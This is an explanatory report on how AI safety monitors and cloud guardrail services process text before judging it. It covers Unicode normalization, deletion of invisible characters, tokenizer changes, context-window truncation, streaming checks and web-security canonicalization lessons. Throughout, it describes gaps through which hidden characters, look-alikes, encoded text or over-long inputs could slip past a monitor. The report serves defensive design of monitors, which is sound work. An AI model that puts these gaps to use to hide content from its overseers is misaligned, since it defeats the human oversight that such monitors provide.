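Trail of Bits recommends replacing the byte that begins each terminal code with a visible placeholder before the text reaches the terminal. The terminal then prints the rest of the code as ordinary characters instead of executing it. The output loses its legitimate colors and progress bars, but hidden text becomes visible. The replacement has to be made in the copy sent to the terminal, because if a monitor cleans only its own copy, it will read the hidden text while the user still can't see it.

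## How does text normalization work, and what does it lose?

A monitor can avoid some of these mismatches by normalizing text before judging it, which means converting variants of the same text to one form. Both spellings of "café" then contain the same code points, so one keyword rule catches both.

"Normalization" can mean converting text to one of Unicode's official normalization forms, deleting invisible characters, ignoring capitalization, or comparing strings by their appearance. Each operation solves a different problem and loses different information, so a developer who says only that a monitor "normalizes" its input hasn't said which characters are gone.

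### The four normalization forms

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms, based on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent texts represent the same characters and should always look and behave the same, like the two versions of é. Compatibility equivalence is looser and links characters that stand for the same thing but may look different, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5, or the single character Ⅳ and the letters IV.

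| Form | Which variants it merges | What it does with accented letters |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | Canonical | Splits them into letter and accent |
| NFC | Canonical | Joins them where a combined character exists |
| NFKD | Canonical and compatibility | Splits them |
| NFKC | Canonical and compatibility | Joins them |

To produce NFC, software first splits every character as far as the canonical rules allow, then puts the accents on each letter into a fixed order, and finally rejoins letters and accents. Suppose someone types a D with a dot above it and then adds a dot below. The program separates the D from its upper dot, moves the lower dot ahead of the upper one, and joins the D to the lower dot. The result is Ḍ followed by a separate upper dot, whichever dot the writer typed first. NFKC follows the same steps, but its first step also replaces compatibility characters.

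All four Unicode normalization forms leave ASCII unchanged, so they usually have no effect on plain English. NFC also makes few visible changes to other text. For example, it replaces the ohm sign with the Greek capital omega, but the two should look the same. NFKC changes much more. It splits ligatures such as ﬁ into separate letters and replaces the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting with ordinary ones.

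NFKC also replaces unusual spaces with ordinary ones, which can matter for AI output. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an April 2025 report that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, put narrow no-break spaces (U+202F), which look like ordinary spaces, into their longer answers. Some people took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. A keyword rule looking for a phrase with ordinary spaces could have missed that phrase in those answers, even though nobody was hiding anything. NFC would not have helped, because it leaves these spaces unchanged.

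Neither NFC nor NFKC removes tag characters, so text hidden in them survives both. Both also leave most look-alikes from different alphabets distinct, because Unicode treats a letter like the Cyrillic а as separate from the Latin a, not as a variant of it. When Nemecek and colleagues tested NFKC on a large set of character pairs, it merged 96% of the compatibility pairs but left 93% of the cross-script look-alikes distinct. It missed the other 4% of compatibility pairs because their Python library used Unicode 14 data while their character list came from Unicode 17, so NFKC can give slightly different results on computers with different Unicode versions.

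### Deleting invisible characters

Unicode gives many invisible characters a property called default-ignorable, meant mainly for software that doesn't support them. A program should draw a box or another symbol for most unsupported characters to show that something is there, but draw nothing for default-ignorable ones. The group includes nearly all formatting characters, variation selectors (which choose between versions of a character's shape), and the whole range that contains the tag characters, including code points that Unicode hasn't assigned yet.

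A monitor can delete every character with this property in one step, including tag characters, soft hyphens and zero-width spaces, without the developer having to list them.

The default-ignorable property doesn't cover everything a reader can't see, however. It excludes spaces, because they take up room on the line, and control characters, including the one that starts a terminal code. The Unicode Consortium wants software to show a visible symbol for any control character it can't interpret, so that nobody can use one to hide something. Deleting default-ignorable characters therefore doesn't remove text hidden by terminal codes. It also leaves white text and link destinations, which consist of ordinary characters.

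### Case folding

Case folding prepares text for comparisons that ignore capitalization. It mostly converts letters to lowercase, but under the Unicode Consortium's *The Unicode Standard, Version 17.0.0* (2025), it also turns the German "heiß" into "heiss", which is one letter longer. Some languages need their own rules. Turkish, for instance, has both a dotted and a dotless i, each with its own capital.

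Case folding can expose a few look-alikes. In many fonts, the capital I at the end of "paypaI" looks like a lowercase L, but folding turns the word into "paypai". It can't expose look-alikes that are already lowercase.

Unicode also defines NFKC_Casefold, an operation that folds case, replaces compatibility characters and deletes default-ignorable ones. Its designers intended it for comparing identifiers, such as usernames and variable names in a program.

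### Comparing skeletons

To catch look-alikes from different alphabets, a program can compare skeletons. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) defines a skeleton as the result of these steps:

1. Put the characters in the order in which they appear on screen, which matters for Hebrew and Arabic.
2. Convert the text to NFD.
3. Delete default-ignorable characters.
4. Replace each character with the representative of its look-alike group, using a published list.
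5. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. The word "paypal" with a Cyrillic а has the same skeleton as the ordinary "paypal", and "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters has the same skeleton as the ordinary "scope".

The Consortium compares skeletons to hash codes, intermediate values that software uses for comparison and nobody is supposed to read. Converting ordinary text to a skeleton can garble it. The digit 1 belongs to the same group as the small L, for example, so "Gate 11" becomes "Gate ll". Giving skeletons to a classifier trained on normal prose would therefore probably be a mistake. A monitor that uses skeletons must also convert the words on its blocklist, or some of them will never match. Skeletons can change when the look-alike list does, so a program that stores them must recompute them after each Unicode update.

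The method was built for short names, where mixing alphabets is often suspicious, but mixing is common in longer text. A Russian article about XML will contain Latin letters, and the company name Toys-Я-Us contains a Cyrillic one. The Consortium also warns that many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words have a possible lookalike in the other alphabet, so a monitor can't treat the existence of a lookalike as a sign of deception.

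This table shows what the operations do to some harmless strings.

| Text | NFC | NFKC | Deleting default-ignorables | Case folding | Skeleton comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "café" with a separate accent | Joins e and accent | Joins e and accent | No change | No change | Matches the other spelling |
| "10 km" with a narrow no-break space | No change | Ordinary space | No change | No change | Matches "10 km" with an ordinary space |
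| "therapist" with a soft hyphen | No change | No change | Removes the hyphen | No change | Matches plain "therapist" |
| The Welsh flag emoji | No change | No change | Leaves a black flag | No change | Matches the black flag |
| "heiß" | No change | No change | No change | "heiss" | Doesn't match "heiss" |
| "scope" in Cyrillic letters | No change | No change | No change | No change | Matches Latin "scope" |

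### Why deletion is delicate

When a program deletes a character, the text on either side joins up. This can help a monitor, since deleting an invisible character inside "funding" restores the word. But it is dangerous when another program deletes the character after the monitor has checked the text.

The Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update Unicode Technical Report #36* (2014) describes a gateway that checks for the word "delete". The gateway lets through "deXlete", where X stands for a code point that Unicode reserves as a noncharacter. If a later program silently drops the X, the system receives "delete", which the gateway was supposed to stop. Some versions of the standard before 5.2 allowed developers to claim that a program preserved the text's meaning even if it dropped such code points.

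Deleting a pattern can also create a new instance of it. If a rule deletes "ab" wherever it occurs, one pass over "aabb" removes the middle two letters and leaves another "ab".

AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes how removing tag characters in Java can create new ones. Java stores each tag character as two halves, so removing a complete character can join stray halves on either side of it. AWS recommends repeating the cleaning until a pass changes nothing. Its Python version needs only one pass because Python doesn't store these characters as halves.

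Repeating the cleaning in this way makes it idempotent, meaning that doing it twice gives the same result as doing it once, or f(f(x)) = f(x). Taking the absolute value of a number is idempotent, but adding 1 isn't. Idempotence matters because a later program may apply the same cleaning again. If that changes the text, the recipient gets something the monitor never judged.

All four normalization forms are idempotent, but combining them with other operations can break this. For example, if a program folds case and then applies NFKC to the single character ㎒, case folding leaves it unchanged and NFKC turns it into "MHz". A second run produces "mhz", so a rule that matches "mhz" would miss the text after only one run. NFKC_Casefold avoids this problem because its mappings already include the result of the repeated steps.

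A monitor that reads an answer while the model is still writing it has to normalize again around each point where two pieces of text join. Each piece can be in NFC while the combined text is not, for example when one piece ends in "a" and the next begins with a circumflex accent.

Code that cleans text can also delete too much. AWS's Java sample removes tag characters and stray halves of surrogate pairs, but it identifies those halves by checking only the last 16 bits of each code point. As written, it would also delete U+1D800, a hand shape in SignWriting, a script for sign languages. AWS doesn't mention this side effect, and a developer testing the code on English would be unlikely to notice it.

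### Leaving a visible marker

A program can replace a character with a marker instead of deleting it. The 2014 draft says programs that convert text between encodings should never skip bytes they can't interpret. They should stop with an error or insert a substitute such as U+FFFD, the replacement character, which usually looks like a question mark in a black diamond. The marker keeps the text on either side from joining into a new word and shows the reader that something was there.

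The Unicode Consortium stopped maintaining this report in 2014. Its notice, *Stabilized Technical Report*, warns that some of the advice may conflict with newer standards. But the current standard, like the report, strongly discourages programs from silently ignoring malformed text. Version 10 of the standard was less clear. Sivonen (2018) of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, complained that it gave filtering out bad data as an example of acceptable handling, although this was more dangerous than signaling an error or inserting a marker. The 2025 edition mentions only the error and the marker.

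This advice is about malformed data and doesn't fully apply to valid but invisible characters. If a monitor replaced an invisible character inside "funding" with a marker, its keyword rule would still miss the word. Deletion suits a copy that the monitor will search, but a marker is safer in text passed to another program.

### Damage to languages and emoji

Under the current standard, a program can claim to have preserved a text's meaning only if it has done nothing more than replace characters with their canonical equivalents. NFC and NFD meet this condition, but NFKC, NFKD and deleting characters do not.

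Some default-ignorable characters are part of correct spelling. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, to keep two letters from connecting. The Unicode Consortium's security standard gives a Persian word that means "a letter" with this character and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without the non-joiner. In Sinhala, the first part of "Sri Lanka" looks wrong without the opposite character, the zero-width joiner.

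Search programs normally ignore both characters, and the Unicode Consortium considers this reasonable for most text. But it warns that "blind filtering" can erase distinctions that matter to readers of some scripts, especially Indic ones. Thai, Khmer and Burmese don't put visible spaces between words, so text in these languages can contain zero-width spaces to mark where words end. A monitor that deletes these spaces may make it harder for its own software to find the words.

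A monitor could be more selective, keeping joiners where they normally have a visible effect and deleting or reporting them elsewhere. For identifiers, the Consortium describes these contexts, such as a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect. The rules aren't perfect, since most of the Tamil sequences they permit look the same with and without the joiner.

Many emoji depend on the same characters. The woman astronaut consists of a woman, a zero-width joiner and a rocket, so deleting the joiner leaves a woman next to a rocket. AWS acknowledges that its cleaning turns some flags into plain black ones, but says this won't affect most business-critical operations. That may be true of an online shop, but it's less reassuring as a general rule for a chatbot, whose users can reasonably expect the Welsh flag to display correctly.

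### Damage to mathematics and code

NFKC can change the value of a number. It turns 10⁵ (100,000) into 105. If a monitor checks an answer's arithmetic on NFKC-normalized text, it may report a mistake that isn't there or miss a real one.

Fractions have a similar problem because NFKC splits ¼ into a 1, a special fraction slash and a 4, which turns "2¼ cups" into "21⁄4 cups". Software that supports the fraction slash can treat all the digits before it as the numerator and display the amount as twenty-one quarters of a cup.

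Mathematicians also use different styles of the same letter for different quantities, and NFKC reduces them all to the plain letter. The Consortium says that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares them to converting text to capitals, which helps find matches but is not always an appropriate change to the text itself.

Most source code consists of ASCII characters, which none of the four normalization forms changes. Non-ASCII characters appear mainly in comments and in the text that a program works with. read262's *Unicode Format-Control Characters*, a section from a copy of the JavaScript standard, explains that JavaScript allows invisible formatting characters in comments, quoted text and search patterns. Deleting them from a comment is usually harmless, but a program that removes zero-width characters may contain those characters in its own search pattern.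 If a cleaner strips them from the source code, the pattern becomes empty and the program stops working, even though the code looks the same.

Case folding is riskier for code, because many programming languages treat "Total" and "total" as different names.

### Uneven effects across languages

Nemecek and colleagues give the best available numbers on how these operations affect different languages. They studied watermarks, hidden patterns that help people check where a text came from. Their watermarks replace characters with look-alikes or insert invisible ones, so they depend on characters that a monitor might clean up.

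The researchers took the same 1,012 sentences in 40 language varieties, written in 24 scripts. They calculated how many hidden bits each character could carry on average, then how much of this capacity remained after various operations.

| Operation | Average share of hiding capacity left |
|---|---|
| NFC | 99% |
| NFKC | 83% |
| Skeleton conversion that keeps invisible characters | 68% |
| NFC and deletion of zero-width characters, as a model of copy and paste | 51% |

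Combining the full skeleton conversion, compatibility replacement and uniform spaces made the watermark undetectable in every language. This was expected, since the researchers chose their substitute characters from the same Unicode lists that the combined operation uses. A look-alike missing from those lists could still get through.

These averages combine scripts with very different results. NFKC left 55–61% of the capacity for substitutions in languages written in the Latin alphabet, but 77–91% in the Brahmic scripts of South and Southeast Asia. It has less to replace in Brahmic text because Unicode contains few compatibility variants of Brahmic letters and many of Latin ones. Brahmic scripts had far fewer look-alikes to begin with, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that more can be hidden in them.

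Deleting zero-width characters had the opposite effect. Afterwards, a detector still needed only about 2 code points of English or Persian text to recognize the watermark, but 93 of Lao. Lao has few look-alike characters, so its watermark depended mostly on the invisible ones.

These results show that one cleaning rule can remove very different amounts in different scripts, so a test on English is weak evidence about the others. Because they measure watermarks, not monitors, they don't show how often a monitor would miss harmful text in Lao, or how often cleaning would damage an ordinary Lao sentence.

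The study also found that in 22 of the 40 language varieties, the original sentences already contained some of the invisible characters that the watermark uses. A monitor that treated every such character as an attack would therefore raise false alarms on ordinary translations in those varieties. According to the study, Unicode's hand-compiled look-alike list also has relatively few entries for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indic characters. Skeleton comparison may well miss more look-alikes in those scripts, although the study didn't test this.

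### A copy for judging and the text for the user

Most of the damage described here matters less if the monitor normalizes only a temporary copy. The Consortium recommends this for loose matching, where a program looks for approximately equal strings. The monitor can reduce its copy to lowercase letters without joiners or superscripts, and the user still receives correct Persian and the right number. The drawback is that the user also receives anything normalization removed from the copy.

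If the operator normalizes the answer itself, the user and the monitor can receive the same characters, but the user also loses any information that normalization discards. NFC is fairly safe, and W3C recommends it for all web content. NFKC and case folding are poor choices for prose, mathematics or code. Deleting tag characters breaks only a few flag emoji, but deleting every default-ignorable character would cause spelling mistakes in several languages.

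Normalization can shorten or lengthen a text. NFKC, for example, expands the single Arabic character U+FDFA, a religious phrase, into 18 code points. A monitor that judges a normalized copy therefore has to record where each character came from, or it may point to the wrong words in the original answer.

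## What do deployed monitors do to text before judging it?

Companies that sell monitors publish how much text their products read and when, but they say little about what happens to the characters before the text is judged. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor are cloud services that take text from a developer and return a verdict, such as a category of harm and its severity. Other developers run a guard model, which is a monitor made from a language model or a smaller classifier, on their own computers.

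### Three cloud services

| Service | Unusual characters | Long text | Streamed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | Cleaning not documented in the API reference | At most 10,000 code points per request | Azure OpenAI's filter holds text back until it has checked it, unless the customer chooses otherwise |
| Bedrock Guardrails | AWS advises customers to remove tag characters themselves, or to block text that contains them | Reports how many of the characters it checked | Holds text back until it has checked it, unless the customer chooses otherwise |
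| Model Armor | Doesn't decode Base64, hexadecimal or URL encoding | Most filters read up to 65,536 tokens | Checks streamed text, in preview since May 2026 |

Microsoft's *Content Safety Service*, the reference for the 2023 version of Azure's text interface, describes the input only as a string with a maximum length. It doesn't mention normalization, invisible characters, markdown, HTML or links. The service may still clean the text internally, but a customer can't tell from the reference.

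The verdict doesn't show what the service did to the text either. When text matches a term on a customer's blocklist, the service returns the term as listed, without the matching passage or its position. A customer who blocks "café" would have to send each spelling of é in a separate request to find out whether the service catches both.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* states that Model Armor doesn't decode text written in Base64 (a way to represent any data with ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols), hexadecimal, URL encoding or a cipher. URL encoding is common in ordinary web addresses, where é often appears as %C3%A9, the hexadecimal form of its two bytes. A browser may show the user é while a monitor that doesn't decode the address receives %C3%A9. The overview doesn't mention Unicode normalization or invisible characters, and it doesn't explain whether the filters process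 markdown as source text or as rendered text.

Model Armor can also check whether web addresses are malicious, but only the first 256 in a text. A normal chat answer won't contain that many, though a long bibliography could. The overview doesn't define what counts as an address, so Model Armor and the program that displays an answer could count different numbers of links in it.

Model Armor extracts the text from PDFs and Office files and scans that, so it should receive white text like the plaintiff's in the Connecticut case. It doesn't screen images embedded in files, so it would miss words that appear only in a picture, though a human reader would see them. Developers can submit a picture in a separate request, and Model Armor then also looks for text in it.

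AWS largely leaves the cleaning of invisible characters to its customers. For tag characters, it suggests either running the cleaning code from the previous section or setting up a "denied topic" in Bedrock Guardrails. A denied topic is normally a subject that an application should avoid, which the customer describes in words with a few sample phrases. Here, the description is a range of code points. AWS warns that denied topics only block or detect text and don't clean it, and it tells customers to test for false alarms. The Welsh flag emoji contains tag characters, so a customer who blocks all of them would lose any answer that includes that flag.

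A topic detector is also an odd tool for this job because it has to generalize from a description and examples, while a simple rule can find every tag character exactly. AWS gives no figures for how reliably the detector generalizes.

### Cleaning text or training on messy text

Instead of normalizing altered text, developers can train a monitor on misspelled and unusual examples so that it learns to recognize them. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a ServiceNow guard model trained this way, with typing errors, swapped characters, paraphrases and reordered sentences added to the training examples.

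A normalization rule handles exactly the characters on its list, so a developer can predict the result. A trained classifier may recognize a variant that nobody listed, but it may also miss a common one, and its developers have to test it to find out which variants it recognizes.

Product descriptions often state which text variants a monitor should catch without specifying whether its classifier reads the raw text, a cleaned copy or both. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a Standard tier that detects undesirable content despite modifications such as typing errors. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* describes a detector for attacks on a model's instructions, including character transformations.

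### What the tokenizer changes

A guard model may judge text that differs from the raw text an operator gives it. Like other language models, it reads tokens, and the tokenizer that produces them can change the text first. Some tokenizers normalize text, convert it to lowercase or remove accents. Others cover only a fixed set of characters and replace the rest with an "unknown" marker. A tokenizer that works on bytes, as GPT-4o's did with the blue heart, can represent any text without loss.

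Suppose an assistant writes "About 10⁵ cafés". Four hypothetical tokenizers could give a guard four different versions of it.

| What the tokenizer does | What the guard reads |
|---|---|
| Works on bytes and changes nothing | About 10⁵ cafés |
| Applies NFKC | About 105 cafés |
| Converts to lowercase and removes accents | about 10⁵ cafes |
| Has no superscript 5 in its vocabulary | About 10, an unknown-character marker, then cafés |

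These changes can help. A guard whose tokenizer merges variant spellings may recognize a word it would otherwise have missed. But replacing unknown characters with a marker erases information. If two different characters both become that marker, no later step inside the guard can tell them apart.

The tokenizer can also undo the operator's choice of normalization. An operator might apply only NFC, to preserve numbers like 10⁵, and then pass the text to a guard whose tokenizer applies NFKC, which turns 10⁵ into 105. The operator's log would then show 10⁵ next to a verdict based on 105.

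A guard and the model it protects often have different tokenizers, so they can read different strings. This matters most when the guard checks the model's input, because it may approve a version that the model never sees. For output, it matters more whether the guard and the recipient read the same text, since the model's tokens have already been converted to text. A person reading the screen doesn't use a tokenizer, but if the recipient is another language model, its tokenizer matters too.

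AWS reports that in its tests, models and the programming environments around them interpreted the same characters very differently. It doesn't name the models or publish measurements, so the finding supports the concern but doesn't show how common the problem is.

With an open guard model, an operator can check for such changes directly by running harmless samples through the tokenizer, converting the tokens back to text and comparing the result with the original. The samples should include accented words, superscripts, emoji and every language the application supports. Some differences, such as an extra space, may come from the conversion back to text, so a person should look at the tokens before concluding that the tokenizer changed the text. If a cloud service doesn't expose its tokens, the operator can only test indirectly, by comparing verdicts.

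### Text that is longer than the guard can read

A guard's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Small guards tend to have small windows because a monitor that checks every answer has to be fast and cheap to run.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a small classifier, LeanGuard, to test whether guards benefit from writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict. LeanGuard has 395 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and gives its verdict in one step. It averaged an F1 score of 82.9 out of 100 on public benchmarks, compared with 82.1 for a reasoning guard about three times its size, and used about a hundredth of the computation. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

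Na trained LeanGuard on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, but in use it reads at most 512, or about 2,000 characters of English by Google's rough estimate of four characters per token. LeanGuard reads the user's request along with the answer it is judging, so a long request leaves less room for the answer.

The paper doesn't explain what happens to text beyond the limit. Software might cut the text off, split it into pieces or return an error, and an operator would need to know which.

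The benchmark scores can't show how much the short window reduces accuracy. Na suggests that 512 tokens are enough because most public benchmarks use short texts or put the decisive content early. That is a fair explanation of the scores, but in a coding assistant's answer or a long report, the decisive content may come after the first 512 tokens. Guards can also fail on shorter texts. When Na set LeanGuard to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, it caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guard.

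Some developers cut off long text. *prompt guard oss small*, the model card of a guard that screens prompts, tells users to truncate the input to 512 tokens to match the training data. The verdict then applies only to the beginning of a longer text, and recording it as a verdict on the whole text is a mistake.

Splitting the text avoids this. When ServiceNow's researchers tested Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which also has a 512-token window, they divided long inputs into overlapping pieces and used the highest score from any piece. Because the pieces overlap, a sentence cut off at the end of one may appear whole in the next. Meaning that depends on two distant parts of the text can still get lost.

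Using the highest score also produces more false alarms on long text. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document of 20 pieces is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Errors within one document are probably related, so the real figure could be lower, but a threshold chosen for short texts may still not suit long ones. A guard with a larger window avoids some of this problem. ServiceNow trained AprielGuard on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, but using it means running a model with 8 billion parameters.

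The cloud services have larger limits and handle them differently. An older preview page for Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* gives a limit of 10,000 characters, above which the service returns an error, which is hard to confuse with approval. API7 makes a gateway (a program that sits between applications and AI models) that splits longer text before sending it to Azure. According to API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the gateway never truncates the text and checks each piece in a separate request.

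The filters for harmful content and prompt injection in Google Cloud's Model Armor read up to 65,536 tokens, or roughly 262,000 characters. If a longer text produces no match, the filter reports that it skipped the check rather than reporting no match. An earlier version of the *Model Armor overview* set the limit for prompt injection at 2,000 tokens and warned that longer text would reduce accuracy without causing an error, so a customer could have received a clean result for text that the filter hadn't judged properly.

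Amazon's service can return the number of characters the guardrail covered and the total number of characters, as defined in AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage*. If the first number is lower, an application can treat the check as incomplete.

Length limits use different units, and the amount of text that fits within some of them depends on the language. Model Armor's filter for sensitive data accepts up to 0.5 megabytes, or about 130,000 tokens of English. Thai and Hindi letters take three bytes each in UTF-8, so the same limit holds about a third as many of them as English letters. Azure allows 10,000 code points, and one Welsh flag emoji uses seven. If an operator normalizes text before sending it, the limit applies to the normalized text.

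### Judging an answer before it is complete

Chat applications usually stream an answer, showing each part as soon as the model has written it. A monitor can hold each part back to check it first, or let the text through and check it in the background.

Bedrock Guardrails checks text before users see it by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls this synchronous mode and says it adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, users get the text immediately, and the guardrail blocks only the text that comes after it detects a problem. This mode can't mask sensitive information, because a user may already have received a phone number, for example, by the time the guardrail detects it.

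Azure OpenAI offers the same choice. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees that, in asynchronous mode, a warning will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude" and the model begins to write them. The filter then reports protected material somewhere between characters 65 and 1,056 and stops the stream. The application has to remove any of the text the user can already see.

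Microsoft counts a passage's position from the start of the prompt, so an application that counts from the start of the answer would remove the wrong words. These positions are also approximate. Removal may come too late to stop an image from leaking data, because the image's address is much shorter than 1,000 characters.

Holding text back solves the timing problem but leaves open where to cut the text. Agents in Amazon Bedrock apply the guardrail every 50 characters unless the developer changes the interval. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) illustrates the setting with an interval of three characters and the text "Hello, I am an Agent". The text arrives in six pieces, "Hel", "lo, ", "I am", " an", " Age" and "nt", so "Hello" and "Agent" are both split. At 50 characters most words stay whole, but a link can still have its label in one piece and its destination in the next. How much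 this matters depends on whether the monitor also receives the earlier pieces.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, a guard for models that handle both text and images. At the end of each sentence, ResponseGuard rereads the whole answer so far and judges it together with the user's request and any image. If the estimated probability of harm reaches a set threshold, the system stops the answer. Na found that this stopped most harmful answers before they were complete. On finished answers, ResponseGuard scored 77.3 on average, slightly above the 76.6 of a larger reasoning guard, and was about 150 times faster.

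The speed matters because the guard rereads all the earlier sentences each time it checks a new one. For an answer of 20 sentences of equal length, it reads a total of 210 sentences instead of 20. Sentence endings are also a poor guide in code, tables and lists of links, which may have none for many lines.

Rereading gives a monitor the earlier text again, but not the text the model hasn't written yet, and later characters can change how earlier ones appear. Until the final parenthesis of `[opening hours](/visit/hours)` arrives, a markdown parser would show the whole string as plain text, including the destination. The parenthesis turns the string into a link and hides the destination. A monitor that judged the rendered text just before that parenthesis would have judged different text from what the user finally sees.

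Code blocks have the same problem on a larger scale. An application can reduce the problem for links by holding each one back until it is complete, but doing the same for a code block could delay the answer by hundreds of lines. Checking the complete answer at the end is more practical for code blocks, although it comes too late for anything already displayed.

### The same monitor in different systems

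The software around a monitor can matter as much as the monitor. For example, two gateways that connect applications to Model Armor handle streamed answers differently. Bifrost's *Google Model Armor* describes a gateway that waits for the complete answer before checking it, so every link and code block is finished, but the wait removes much of the benefit of streaming for the user. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* warns that unsafe text may appear briefly in some streamed answers before the gateway cuts it off. Google has since added its own support for streams, which Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list as a preview feature from May 12, 2026.

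Settings can also determine whether a monitor reads the output at all. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which similarly connects to Bedrock Guardrails, checks only the user's input by default, so a developer has to turn on output checks. The developer also chooses how many tokens the gateway collects before each check. A smaller number allows earlier blocking but requires more requests to the guardrail.

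Agents give monitors more places to check text. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four: the user's input, the agent's calls to tools, the tools' responses and the final output. Text can have a different form at each point. For example, tool calls often use JSON, which can store é as the six characters \u00e9. The tool converts these back to the letter before acting, so a keyword rule that reads the tool call without decoding it may miss a word it would catch in the final output.

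An application also needs to know when a check didn't run. With Azure OpenAI, if the filter is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered with an error message, which Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* tells developers to look for. API7's gateway instead blocks the request by default if Azure's service fails. Blocking is safer but turns a fault in the monitor into an outage for users. Under either policy, an application shouldn't assume that text without a warning has passed, because the filter may have failed, skipped a text that was too long, or read only the first part of it.

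## What did web security learn about checking text before use?

Web servers, network monitors and browsers had these problems long before AI monitors did. They receive text that can be spelled several ways, check it, and pass it to a program that may read it differently. Security engineers have published reports of the resulting failures since the 1990s, and browsers now include some of their fixes.

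### Decode before the check, and not after it

A program should canonicalize its input, or convert it to one agreed form, before deciding whether the input is acceptable. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses that dates from 2006, covers programs that check input before canonicalizing it. Its example is a program that accepts only file paths starting with "/safe_dir/". The path "/safe_dir/../" passes this check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the path leads to "/", the top of the file system. If the program works out the real path before checking it, it rejects the request.

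A flaw in Microsoft's web server IIS shows why a program must not decode text again after checking it. To find the right file, a server has to undo URL encoding, in which %20 stands for a space. IIS decoded the requested file's name, checked whether the visitor was allowed to access the file, and then decoded the name a second time. According to CERT/CC's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001), the second decoding could turn an approved name into the name of a file outside the public folders, and outsiders could use this to run commands on the server. IIS did decode the name before the check, as the rule requires, but the check failed because the second decoding changed the name again.

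Programmers still make this kind of mistake. GCVE's *CWE-180* lists 74 vulnerabilities of this type, including one published in February 2026 in the web server Caddy. Caddy chose where to split a path by calculating a position in a lowercased copy. Lowercasing can change the length of a text, so the position could be wrong for the original. A monitor that uses a normalized copy runs the same risk.

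ATO Pathways reproduces a US Defense Department security rule under the title *The application must protect from canonical representation vulnerabilities*. The rule gives a good general description of the weakness, which is that programmers write code for one form of data and the code then runs on another.

Under this rule, an AI monitor should check text after the application's last decoding step. If a tool converts \u00e9 to é before it acts, the monitor should judge the é. MITRE recommends decoding input to the form that the application uses internally, which gives a web server a definite stopping point. A monitor also has one when the recipient is a program with known decoding steps. But a person or another language model can choose to decode the text further, so no list of steps covers everything such a recipient might do.

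*Encode and Escape Data*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, tells developers to encode output just before passing it to the target system, which leaves other programs little opportunity to change it. It also tells them to specify a character set, such as UTF-8, for every output. If they don't, MITRE explains, the next program may use a different one and treat ordinary characters as special. The Language Log readers whose software displayed invisible characters as accented letters had a harmless version of this problem.

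### One agreed form for a web address

Some checks look for an address in a list, which works only if the address and its list entry are written the same way. Browsers use Google Safe Browsing to warn people about dangerous sites. It compares hashes, which are codes calculated from the text of each address. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, so an address that differs even slightly from the listed one doesn't match.

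Google's *URLs and Hashing* therefore specifies every step for turning the address in the browser into the text that gets hashed. This table applies the steps to an invented, harmless address. It omits the leading "http://", which stays the same.

| Step | Address afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | `WWW.Example.com/visit//old/../caf%c3%a9%2520menu?day=mon#lunch` |
| Remove tabs and line breaks | No change |
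| Remove the part after # | `WWW.Example.com/visit//old/../caf%c3%a9%2520menu?day=mon` |
| Decode | `WWW.Example.com/visit//old/../café%20menu?day=mon` |
| Decode again | `WWW.Example.com/visit//old/../café menu?day=mon` |
| Convert the domain to lowercase | `www.example.com/visit//old/../café menu?day=mon` |
| Resolve the two dots | `www.example.com/visit//café menu?day=mon` |
| Merge repeated slashes | `www.example.com/visit/café menu?day=mon` |
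| Encode unusual characters | `www.example.com/visit/caf%C3%A9%20menu?day=mon` |

The part after the # only marks a place on the page. The space needs two rounds of decoding because someone encoded it twice. %25 stands for a percent sign, so %2520 becomes %20 and then a space. The two dots cancel the folder "old". Finally, the browser encodes the é and the space again, always using capital letters in the codes. A tidier version of the same address gives the same result.

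The browser then checks eight strings, which combine two hosts (www.example.com and example.com) with four paths: the full path with and without "?day=mon", the folder /visit/, and the root of the site. One entry on Google's list can therefore cover a whole folder or site. A longer address can produce up to 30 strings.

Google's instruction to keep decoding is compatible with MITRE's advice never to decode the same input twice, because Safe Browsing uses the decoded result only as a key for searching a list. The browser still requests the original address. Two different addresses can occasionally produce the same key, for example if one file's name contains a space and another's has the three characters %20 in its place. This is acceptable for a warning service, but a server that confused the two addresses could send the wrong file.

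The right canonical form also depends on its use. Google's steps don't merge the two Unicode spellings of é in a path, so the version with a separate accent would become `cafe%CC%81`. This is sensible for addresses, because a server may store different files under the two names. A keyword rule, however, needs the two spellings merged so that it catches the word in either form.

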